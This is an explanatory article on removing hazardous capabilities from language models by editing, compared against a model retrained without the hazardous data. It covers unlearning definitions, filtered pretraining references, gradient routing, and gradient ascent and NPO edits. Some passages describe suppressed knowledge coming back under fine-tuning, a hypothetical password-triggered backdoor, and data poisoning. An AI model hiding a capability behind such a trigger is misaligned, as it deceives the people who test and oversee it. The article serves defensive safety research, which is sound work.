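# Removing a hazardous capability from a language model by combining partial edits, compared with retraining without it

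## What removing a capability means, and why retraining is the standard

A large language model learns its abilities from the text it trains on, and its developer may discover after training that one of them is dangerous, such as the ability to give real help with building a weapon or breaking into computer systems. Removing a capability means changing the model so that it loses that ability and keeps the rest. Researchers usually call this work "machine unlearning". *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early research to the "right to be forgotten" in European Union privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. Researchers later extended unlearning to copyrighted text, toxic content and dangerous capabilities.

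One way for the developer to remove the ability is to take the documents that taught it out of the training data and train a new model from the start by the same procedure. The result is the retrained reference. Retraining takes a lot of computation. The original training of Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). Finding the documents among trillions of words can also be a lot of work.

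The other way is to edit the trained model directly, at a small fraction of the cost of retraining. A partial edit tends to leave some of the capability behind, or to hide it without removing it, so developers combine several. Whether the combined edit has worked depends on how closely the edited model resembles the retrained one, and this resemblance can be defined in more than one way.

### Weights, losses and nats

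A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted some text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0.03 if the model gave it a probability of 97% and 1.39 if it gave it 25%.

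Pretraining is the first and by far the longest phase of training, and uses a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data, for a narrower purpose. Many edits are fine-tuning with an unusual loss, such as one that trains the model to predict hazardous text less accurately.

An edit needs a forget set of examples that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set of examples that represent what it should keep. Collateral damage is any loss of abilities that the edit was meant to leave alone. In privacy work, the two sets together make up the training data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains that in work on capabilities, the sets are curated samples that don't have to come from the training data.

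To compare two models, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference gives each possible answer $x$ the probability $P(x)$ and the edited model gives it $Q(x)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The result is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they part. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take a question with four options on which the reference has nothing to go on, so that it spreads its probability evenly. The figures here are invented:

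| Model | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Original model | 97% | 1% | 2.08 nats |
| Edited model A | 40% | 20% | 0.05 nats |
| Edited model B | 1% | 33% | 0.60 nats |

(The order matters: with the original model as $P$ and the reference as $Q$, the 2.08 becomes 1.22.)

Model B is twelve times as far from the reference as model A, although it would rank first if models were judged only by how few right answers they gave. The distance is large because model B reliably avoids the right answer, which a model can hardly do unless its weights still carry some trace of which answer is right. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make the general point that a blanket refusal can drive test scores towards zero while moving the model away from the one that retraining would have produced.

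### The retrained reference as a formal target

Lee and colleagues call the retrained reference the "oracle", and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) calls it the "gold" model. Strictly, the reference is a family of models, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance, and two training runs on identical data end with different weights. A definition of closeness therefore has to compare distributions rather than single models.

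Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{U}$ for the edit. Then $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$ is the model trained without $S$, and $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)$ is the edited one. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, adopted a measure of closeness from differential privacy, the theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. In the form now usual, an edit achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ and every set $R$ of possible models,

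$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$
$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta.$$

This condition requires edited models to have any given property about as often as retrained models do. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the two frequencies, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a property that 20% of retrained models share must appear in roughly 17% to 23% of edited models. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning, where the two distributions are identical. Yoon and colleagues allow any reasonable measure of distance in place of this one, provided that the comparison is always with retraining.

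Neel and colleagues could prove that an edit meets the definition for convex problems, where the loss has no misleading local minima. Their method takes a few training steps on the remaining data, which is enough to bring the weights within a known distance of the best possible ones, and then adds random noise large enough to cover that distance. Neural networks offer no such guarantee about where training ends up, so for language models the definition states the aim, and researchers have to rely on measurement instead of proof. In a 2023 competition that Liu describes, each entrant's method had to produce 512 edited models, and the organisers compared their distribution with that of 512 retrained ones. Those were small image networks, and training a large language model 512 times for a comparison is impractical.

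### Untraining and unlearning

The formula doesn't specify what belongs in $S$, and for a hazardous capability that choice largely determines what counts as removal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. Untraining reverses the effect of having trained on the particular examples in the forget set. Unlearning removes the whole behaviour that those examples represent, including whatever the model learned from examples outside the forget set.

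Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes gets the star wrong because few other stars remain to learn from, but it still gets both circles right because the remaining data include several more circles. This result counts as complete success at untraining. To unlearn "being a circle or a star", the edited model would have to match one that never trained on any circle or star, and they assume for the illustration that such a model misclassifies all circles and stars.

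Real classifiers behave in much the same way. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), an image classifier retrained without the forget set still labelled 92.06% of it correctly, almost the same as its 92.18% on test images. The result is different when the forget set is a whole class. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), the original model scored between 89% and 98% on each of the ten classes, but classifiers retrained without a class scored 0% on it.

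These cases differ in how much a given example matters to the finished model. One can score an example by the chance that a model gets it right after training on it, minus the chance that a model gets it right without training on it. A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, because no model would arrive at that label otherwise. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to zero, and the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model as it is. Documents about a hazardous subject will often score close to zero too. Suppose that ten thousand of them bear on some technique and the developer lists a hundred for removal. A model retrained without the hundred may be as capable as before, in which case an edit that matched it perfectly would not reduce the capability.

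Removing a hazardous capability therefore requires unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense. They write $S^{\text{full}}$ for all the training examples that express the behaviour, with the forget set $S$ as a representative sample of it, and they require the edited model to be indistinguishable from $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$. The edit must generalise from the sample to the rest, which is difficult for methods that were mostly developed for untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which such methods failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corruption. The definition also affects the choice of test. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a model trained on a given example, is a sensible check on untraining, but it can fail to detect any of the listed documents while the capability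 is intact.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data. They treat the removal of hazardous knowledge as a matter of policy, because somebody has to decide whether "hazardous" covers only explicit instructions or also the general chemistry behind them. In their view, WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measures whether a capability has been suppressed and doesn't test whether the model is equivalent to a retrained one.

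Defining the target does require judgement, but only in drawing the boundary of $S^{\text{full}}$. Lee and colleagues draw theirs around all content directly related to the capability. Once a developer has drawn this boundary, the model trained without everything inside it is as definite a target as any in privacy work. Some abilities have no sensible boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues name edge detection in images, which a network may learn from many different kinds of example, and they leave such cases outside their definition. A hazardous ability that depended mostly on general reasoning would raise the same difficulty.

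Critics of retraining as a standard object that the retrained reference may produce plausible falsehoods where it lacks information, and may still answer some of the hazardous questions from general knowledge or from sources outside the boundary. Yoon and colleagues reply that neither is a flaw in the reference. They argue that if data the developer chose to keep support an answer, a correctly edited model should give that answer too, and that a developer who wants the model to stay silent regardless has a different goal, such as training it to refuse. This seems right, and it means that the target score on a hazardous test is whatever the reference scores, which may well be above chance.

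### Suppression and removal

When an edited model fails a hazardous question, the capability may be suppressed or removed. It is suppressed if the model has stopped showing it but the weights still support it. Removal means that the weights support the capability no better than those of the retrained reference do.

For single facts there is a stricter test that needs no reference. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It was 1948. Had it been 1949, the training text would have read differently and the original model's weights would have come out differently. If $Y$ is the answer and $\theta$ the original weights, an edit $U$ removes the fact completely when

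$$I(U(\theta),\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody could then work out from the edited weights which of the two histories the model came from. A model whose training data contain no trace of the answer passes automatically. The test applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, though, and a capability is rarely a list of those, which is why comparison with a retrained reference remains the more general standard.

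There is some evidence about what suppression looks like inside a network. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that acquire new knowledge during an edit that stops the model from displaying the old knowledge. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tests models at points along a straight line from the original weights to the edited ones. Little changes for much of the distance. Then word-for-word recall falls, and later so does the ability to answer questions about the same material, a sequence the paper calls "first suppress, then unlearn". But these tests measure only the model's outputs, so the later stage could as easily be deeper suppression as removal.

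Suppression is enough, as Yoon and colleagues accept, when the only risk is that a user will get the model to disclose something. It is not enough when other people can fine-tune the model, or when the developer cannot foresee every way a user might ask for the information. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned edited models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on other, independent ones.

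### Three ways to match the reference

An edited model can match the retrained reference in its answers, its internal state, or how hard it is to teach the capability again.

Matching the internal state is the strongest of these. If the edited and retrained weights follow the same distribution, so does anything computed from them, including the model's answers and how quickly it relearns the capability. Neel and colleagues distinguished a version of this standard from a weaker one. The stronger version requires everything the training system stores to be indistinguishable from what retraining would produce, while the weaker one requires this only of the published model. But nobody can check whether a large language model meets the stronger standard by comparing individual weights, because two models that were both retrained would also have different weights.

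Answers are easy to compare, but matching answers are weak evidence that a capability has been removed. Any test covers only some of the possible prompts. Even a test that covered them all would not show how quickly a model could relearn the capability, because that depends on how its outputs change when its weights change. A toy model with two weights illustrates this. Its skill is $a\times b$, where $a$ is stored knowledge and $b$ is a switch. The original has $a=5$ and $b=1$, so its skill is 5. An edit sets $b$ to 0, which reduces the skill to 0. A retrained reference with $a=0.1$ and $b=0$ also has skill 0, so the two models answer every question identically. But raising $b$ by 0.1 in each gives the edited model a skill of 0.5 and the reference a skill of 0.01. Actual training would widen the gap, because the size of its step on $b$ is proportional to $a$. Lee and colleagues found the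 same pattern in small language models. An original model that they had trained to match a reference's outputs almost perfectly still relearned the capability much faster than the reference did.

A model can also match a retrained model exactly and still have the hazardous capability. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which deals with exact deletion at the level of a model's state, warns that matching that state exactly is a different goal from changing the model's behaviour. If retraining left out only a hundred documents out of ten thousand, a model that matched the result perfectly would still show the dangerous behaviour.

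That makes the difficulty of relearning the most useful of the three for a developer worried about misuse. It tests more than the model's answers and requires no comparison of weights, but it does need the retrained model as a reference. Deeb and Roger argue that relearning time means little alone, because recovery after a given number of steps could mean either that the information was hidden or that the model learned it afresh. The retrained model provides a baseline, which is above zero. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, the paper's own relearning procedure brought classifiers that had never trained on a class to between 12% and 54% accuracy on it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same comparison for fine-tuning on harmless data, which tends to bring forgotten content back in an edited model but ideally recovers none in a retrained one.

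Recovery much faster than the reference's is a clear sign of suppression, but slow recovery might mean either that the edit removed the capability or that it made the model hard to fine-tune. The discussion under Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* includes a hypothetical model that resists all fine-tuning yet produces the hazardous information when the prompt contains a password. Such a model would pass a fine-tuning test. Examining the weights as well is a partial safeguard. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports that the distance between the edited and original weights helps predict how well an edit resists relearning.

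The developer first builds the retrained reference model, at whatever scale is feasible, because every later measurement depends on it. The developer then chooses single edits, each of which leaves its own characteristic residue, and decides how to combine them. An optional next step is distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, to carry the edited behaviour into weights that no longer hold the old knowledge. The developer then measures the distance to the reference and tests whether the capability comes back. Some developers instead start with a model trained on filtered data and add edits to that. The developer needs all these steps to judge which parts of retraining a combined edit can replace.

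## Making the retrained reference model

A developer who edits a model to avoid the cost of retraining will rarely want to retrain it just to check the edit. Researchers have therefore used several kinds of reference, from a complete second training run to a short fine-tuning run. The cheaper kinds can substitute for a retrained model only in some respects.

### Four kinds of reference

The kind that takes the most computation is a model of the original's size, pretrained from scratch without the hazardous material. Only this kind fully fits the definition and can therefore serve for every comparison. It requires a second pretraining run, and another for each different boundary the developer wants to try. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared five versions of a model that covered different specialist subjects. Making all five by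 filtering took five times the computation of one ordinary run.

A design that needs less compute uses a pair of small models. Researchers train one with the forget material and one without it, then edit the first and measure how closely it matches the second. A pair can show whether a method approximates retraining at all, and pairs of several sizes can show whether the method improves or worsens as models grow. But a small pair can't give the score that a large retrained model would get, and a small model may not have the dangerous capability at all. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models of up to 254 million parameters (weights) and judged them too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for something dangerous.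 Below 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models scored too low on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had any effect, so at those sizes they measured the loss on medical text.

Continued training falls between these designs and plain fine-tuning. Researchers make two copies of a model whose training data never included the forget material, then train one further with that material and the other without it, so only this last stretch of training happens twice. Roland and colleagues tested a similar method, which they call model branching. They trained a base model on general text, then fine-tuned copies of it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp (a little-used programming language), with general text mixed in. At 800 million parameters, the copies came close to models that had trained on the same subject from the start, both on that subject and on the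 others.

But the specialist text made up only about 1% of the data, and Roland and colleagues warn that the results may diverge with a larger share or repeated passes over it. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning may teach a subject less effectively than pretraining does. An original model made this way may therefore be easier to edit than one that acquired the capability over the whole of pretraining. The design also needs a starting model that lacks the capability. If the model learned it in pretraining, both copies start with it, and training one of them further without the forget set does not produce a reference model that lacks it.

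The reference that takes the least compute to make comes from fine-tuning alone. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books, both start with an ordinary pretrained model. Fine-tuning one copy on all of the benchmark's text produces the original model, and fine-tuning another copy on the retain set alone produces the reference. The invented authors do not appear in the pretraining data, so TOFU's reference has learned nothing about the ones in the forget set. It can stand in for a model that never learned certain facts in a brief final phase of training. Rathi and Radford object that much of the work on unlearning tests this sort of knowledge rather than capabilities, and that the tests of dangerous capabilities need large models. Fine-tuning on the retain set cannot produce a reference for an ability that came from pretraining, because the resulting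 model would still have the ability.

### The *Deep Ignorance* models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on unfiltered and filtered versions of the same data, aiming to remove the knowledge tested by the biology part of WMDP. They published the models, which are in effect references of the kind that takes the most compute to train.

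The filtering began with a list of keywords, which the language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 documents that WMDP's creators supply as examples of the knowledge to remove. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work, the finished list had about 6,000 terms and there were over 400 million documents to screen. A program searched every document for these terms and kept those that contained fewer than two. About 91% of documents passed this stage. The search used almost no compute because it did not require a neural network.

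The other 9% could then go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, including papers on the hazardous subject, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimated the probability that each document belonged to the hazardous subject, and the program dropped those above a set threshold. This second stage was meant to keep harmless documents that happened to contain two of the keywords. It used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the filtering as a whole took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

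O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier for only one of their filtered models, and only in the last part of its training. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in an annealing phase, a final stage with a larger share of instructional and specialist text.

| Model | Filter in main phase | Documents removed | Filter in annealing | Documents removed |
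|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| Strong filter | Keywords | 8.42% | Keywords | 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Keywords | 8.42% | Keywords, then classifier | 4.96% |

Testing what the models had learned was hard because some of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on these questions, where chance is 25%. They therefore discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options together, and they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

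On the second test, with no helpful information in the prompt, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had edited with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal activity that hazardous text produces. If the filtered model is the target, the edited models scored too low, which is not evidence of more thorough removal.

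The filtered models showed no apparent loss on the 53 non-biology subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They also resisted fine-tuning far better than the edited models, although they could still use hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the collection as a test bed for unlearning research. Anyone can take the unfiltered model as the original, edit it, and compare the result with a filtered model of the same size and design.

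Removing documents leaves a smaller dataset, so "the same training procedure" could mean several things. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents, to reach the same 550 billion tokens. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered a larger pool of documents, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. Shilov and colleagues also kept the number of training steps the same, and their filtered models finished slightly better on general subjects than the unfiltered one, having spent more of their training on those subjects. A difference like this is unrelated to the hazardous capability, but it still counts as part of the distance between an edited model and the reference.

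### Missed and mislabelled documents

If the filter misses hazardous documents, the reference model keeps some of the hazardous capability, and so does any edited model that matches it. The filter can also remove harmless documents, so that the reference model lacks knowledge of related subjects and an edit that correctly preserved this knowledge looks worse than it is.

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the documents it catches that are hazardous. For the *Deep Ignorance* filter that removed over 8% of the data, Shilov and colleagues give a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. More than half of what it removed was therefore harmless, as expected, since its designers chose to err towards removing too much. Even with a recall of 98%, the filter would miss 80,000 hazardous documents if 1% of 400 million documents concerned the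 hazardous subject.

A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how good a reference model it will produce. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the scan and tried adding Sonnet's judgement in a two-step filter. The two-step filter failed. The model trained on its output did slightly better on WMDP than the model trained on everything. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic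 ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

The small classifier worked better alone. Filtering with it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in scores on MMLU, code and prose. Guessing earns 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in the above-chance score, which means two-thirds of that score survived. The remainder could come from documents the filter missed or from general science that it was right to keep. The score doesn't show which, and this matters to a developer using the model as a reference, because missed documents would make the target too lenient.

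Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping a classifier's labels at random before training models of up to 521 million parameters. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Raising the error rate slightly from there made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Lowering the classifier's threshold partly remedied this, because even a poor classifier then catches nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of ordinary text. A large enough model can still learn ordinary abilities from what is left, although every aggressive filter reduced general performance somewhat. That tradeoff is reasonable for a developer who wants a safe model to release, but for a reference model it replaces the error of keeping medical text with the error of removing ordinary text.

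Rathi and Radford's main proposal is to filter single tokens instead of whole documents, which reduces both kinds of error. A hazardous passage often sits inside a harmless document, so a document filter has to keep both or remove both. They trained models of 521 million parameters after using each method to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When models had the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at biology, the related subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

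There are two ways to filter a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder replaces the token. Removal is closer to training without the data, because a model trained with loss masking still reads the medical words and can learn something about how they relate to the words around them.

### Confining the capability to weights that can be deleted

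Labels will always be incomplete, so some researchers have looked for training methods that depend on them less. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used labels to decide which weights learn from a piece of text, rather than whether the model trains on it. A training example's gradient specifies how to adjust each weight. They blocked or shrank parts of the gradient to direct what the model learned from hazardous text into a chosen region of the network, then deleted that region.

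In their main language experiment, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland, about 20% of the stories. On selected tokens in these stories, training changed mainly the added neurons. The researchers then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

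A model retrained on filtered data resisted relearning best when every forget story was labeled. When only some were labeled, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after both models were retrained on 64 forget stories. However, gradient routing also worsened performance on the retain set, and the drop grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled stories builds useful features in the chosen region. When the model then trains on an unlabelled story about a forest, it uses those features to predict the story, so little error is left for the rest of the network to learn from. Filtering has no such effect, because the model learns in the ordinary way from every story the filter misses.

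Cloud and colleagues got more modest results with a 700-million-parameter model, in which they routed only 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on WMDP's biology documents, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a brief retraining on two of the biology documents, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the biology documents. The remaining effect specific to biology was small, but it held up when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation.

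Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. In their largest model it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. (Attention heads carry information between positions in the text.) Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text with a hazardous label changes only the reserved weights.
- Text with a harmless label passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to manage without them.
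- Text without a confident label trains the whole model normally.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

To measure how much information leaks into the other weights, they trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. One model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, and after deletion it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so less than 1% of the information had leaked. With data filtering the figure is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, at least between 8 million and 64 million parameters. The method did slow general learning. The final model was about as good at English as a 99% filtered model four-fifths of the way through its training.

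Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared their method with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model and retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. Their method needed 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

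The model may be worse at biology than a filtered model because it was damaged, and no perfectly filtered Wikipedia exists to settle the question. Two findings suggest that damage isn't the whole explanation. The model's loss rose broadly across biology text rather than in a few extreme places, and it took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model did.

Roland and colleagues applied the idea to larger models by giving each specialist subject a small removable module of its own. They scored models by a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run that an ordinary model takes to become equally good at the subject. A lower ratio on a removed subject means more thorough removal. When all the labels were present, switching a module off gave nearly the same results as never training on the subject. When half were missing, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for the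 modular model and 0.85 for the filtered ones. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model that had never trained on one topic, and so was a correct reference, still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on it, because it had learned most of the same language from other stories.

One such training run produces both an original model, with the module on, and an approximate reference, with it off. This would save a developer most of the cost of training a separate reference, but only for a subject chosen before pretraining. The approximation is also untested in some important cases. For instance, Roland and colleagues don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

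### Filtering and model size

A developer who relies on a pair of small models has to assume that filtering works similarly in large ones. So far, it has worked better in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one on medical text. At the largest size, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation the filtered model had used if the filter removed tokens, and about one-thirtieth if it removed documents. Both effects grew steadily with size. The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

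Roland and colleagues found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model mostly learns the general patterns of language, which any text teaches, while a larger one goes on to learn things that only specialist text contains. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap also widened between 8 million and 3 billion parameters in models trained on protein sequences. The unfiltered models improved quickly with size on the proteins that the filter had removed, and the filtered models improved more slowly.

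If this holds for larger models, the original and the retrained reference would differ more at full size than they do in a small pair. An edit that closes most of the gap in the small pair might close a much smaller share of the gap in the large one.

The trend could also reverse. Larger models learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable one could learn a dangerous ability from the few documents the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, which found that the number of documents an attacker must plant to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. This suggests that larger models require more accurate filters. The evidence is indirect, because attackers design their documents to have the greatest possible effect, unlike a biology paper that the filter missed. The direct measurements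 all favour larger models, but they stop at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so the variation between repeated runs at those sizes is unknown.

### What developers disclose

Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among the large developers that say they filter hazardous material out of their training data, and Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. These statements are of little use to outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public ones in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Anthropic's study by Chen and colleagues goes further than most by comparing classifiers and reporting scores, but it describes the model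 only as medium-sized.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi), and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins.

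An outside researcher can't check an edit just by knowing that a developer filtered its data. The comparison also needs a second model that differs only in that its training included the missing documents. The *Deep Ignorance* collection includes such a model.

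## The single edits and what each leaves behind

The developer can now edit the original model to bring it closer to the retrained reference. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the main families of edits up to mid-2026 and found none that made a model equivalent to a retrained one. Some edits train the model to give different outputs, some change how it processes hazardous text internally, and some alter chosen weights. Each kind leaves part of the capability in a different place.

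### Edits to outputs

The simplest edit is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set in the hope of running the original training backwards. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The edit minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

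which makes every text in the forget set $S$ less likely.

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score. If the hazardous token has probability $p$, a step of gradient ascent pushes its score down in proportion to $1-p$. The push therefore grows stronger as the token becomes less likely, and it never stops. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the invented authors in TOFU, the edited model came closest to the reference at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. If gradient ascent continues too long, models lose their general abilities and produce gibberish.

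Gradient difference adds an ordinary training loss on the retain set $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This protects whatever the retain set covers, but the forget term still has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the forgetting down. They adapted it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\beta$ for a constant that the developer sets, the loss is

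$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

In effect, NPO multiplies the push of gradient ascent by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_0^\beta)$, that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-token answer to which the original model gave 97%, and with $\beta=1$, the figures are:

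| Current probability | Push under gradient ascent | NPO's weight | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A smaller $\beta$ weakens this brake, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the weights move a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Of the methods they tried on TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss produced a model that was still statistically hard to distinguish from the reference after forgetting 10% of the authors and that kept most of its general ability. The model gave fluent, wrong answers phrased like the right ones.

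NPO slows down but has no built-in stopping point. At 25%, the reference's level in the earlier four-option example, it pushes ten times as hard as it did at the start. Neither loss includes information about the reference, so the outcome depends on how long the developer trains. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) makes this objection to the whole group. A developer could stop the push at a fixed forget-set loss $\tau$ by using the penalty $\max(0,\tau-\mathcal{L}_F)$, where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the current loss. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) reports that this worked on forecasting models only where the preset threshold happened to fall near the reference's loss.

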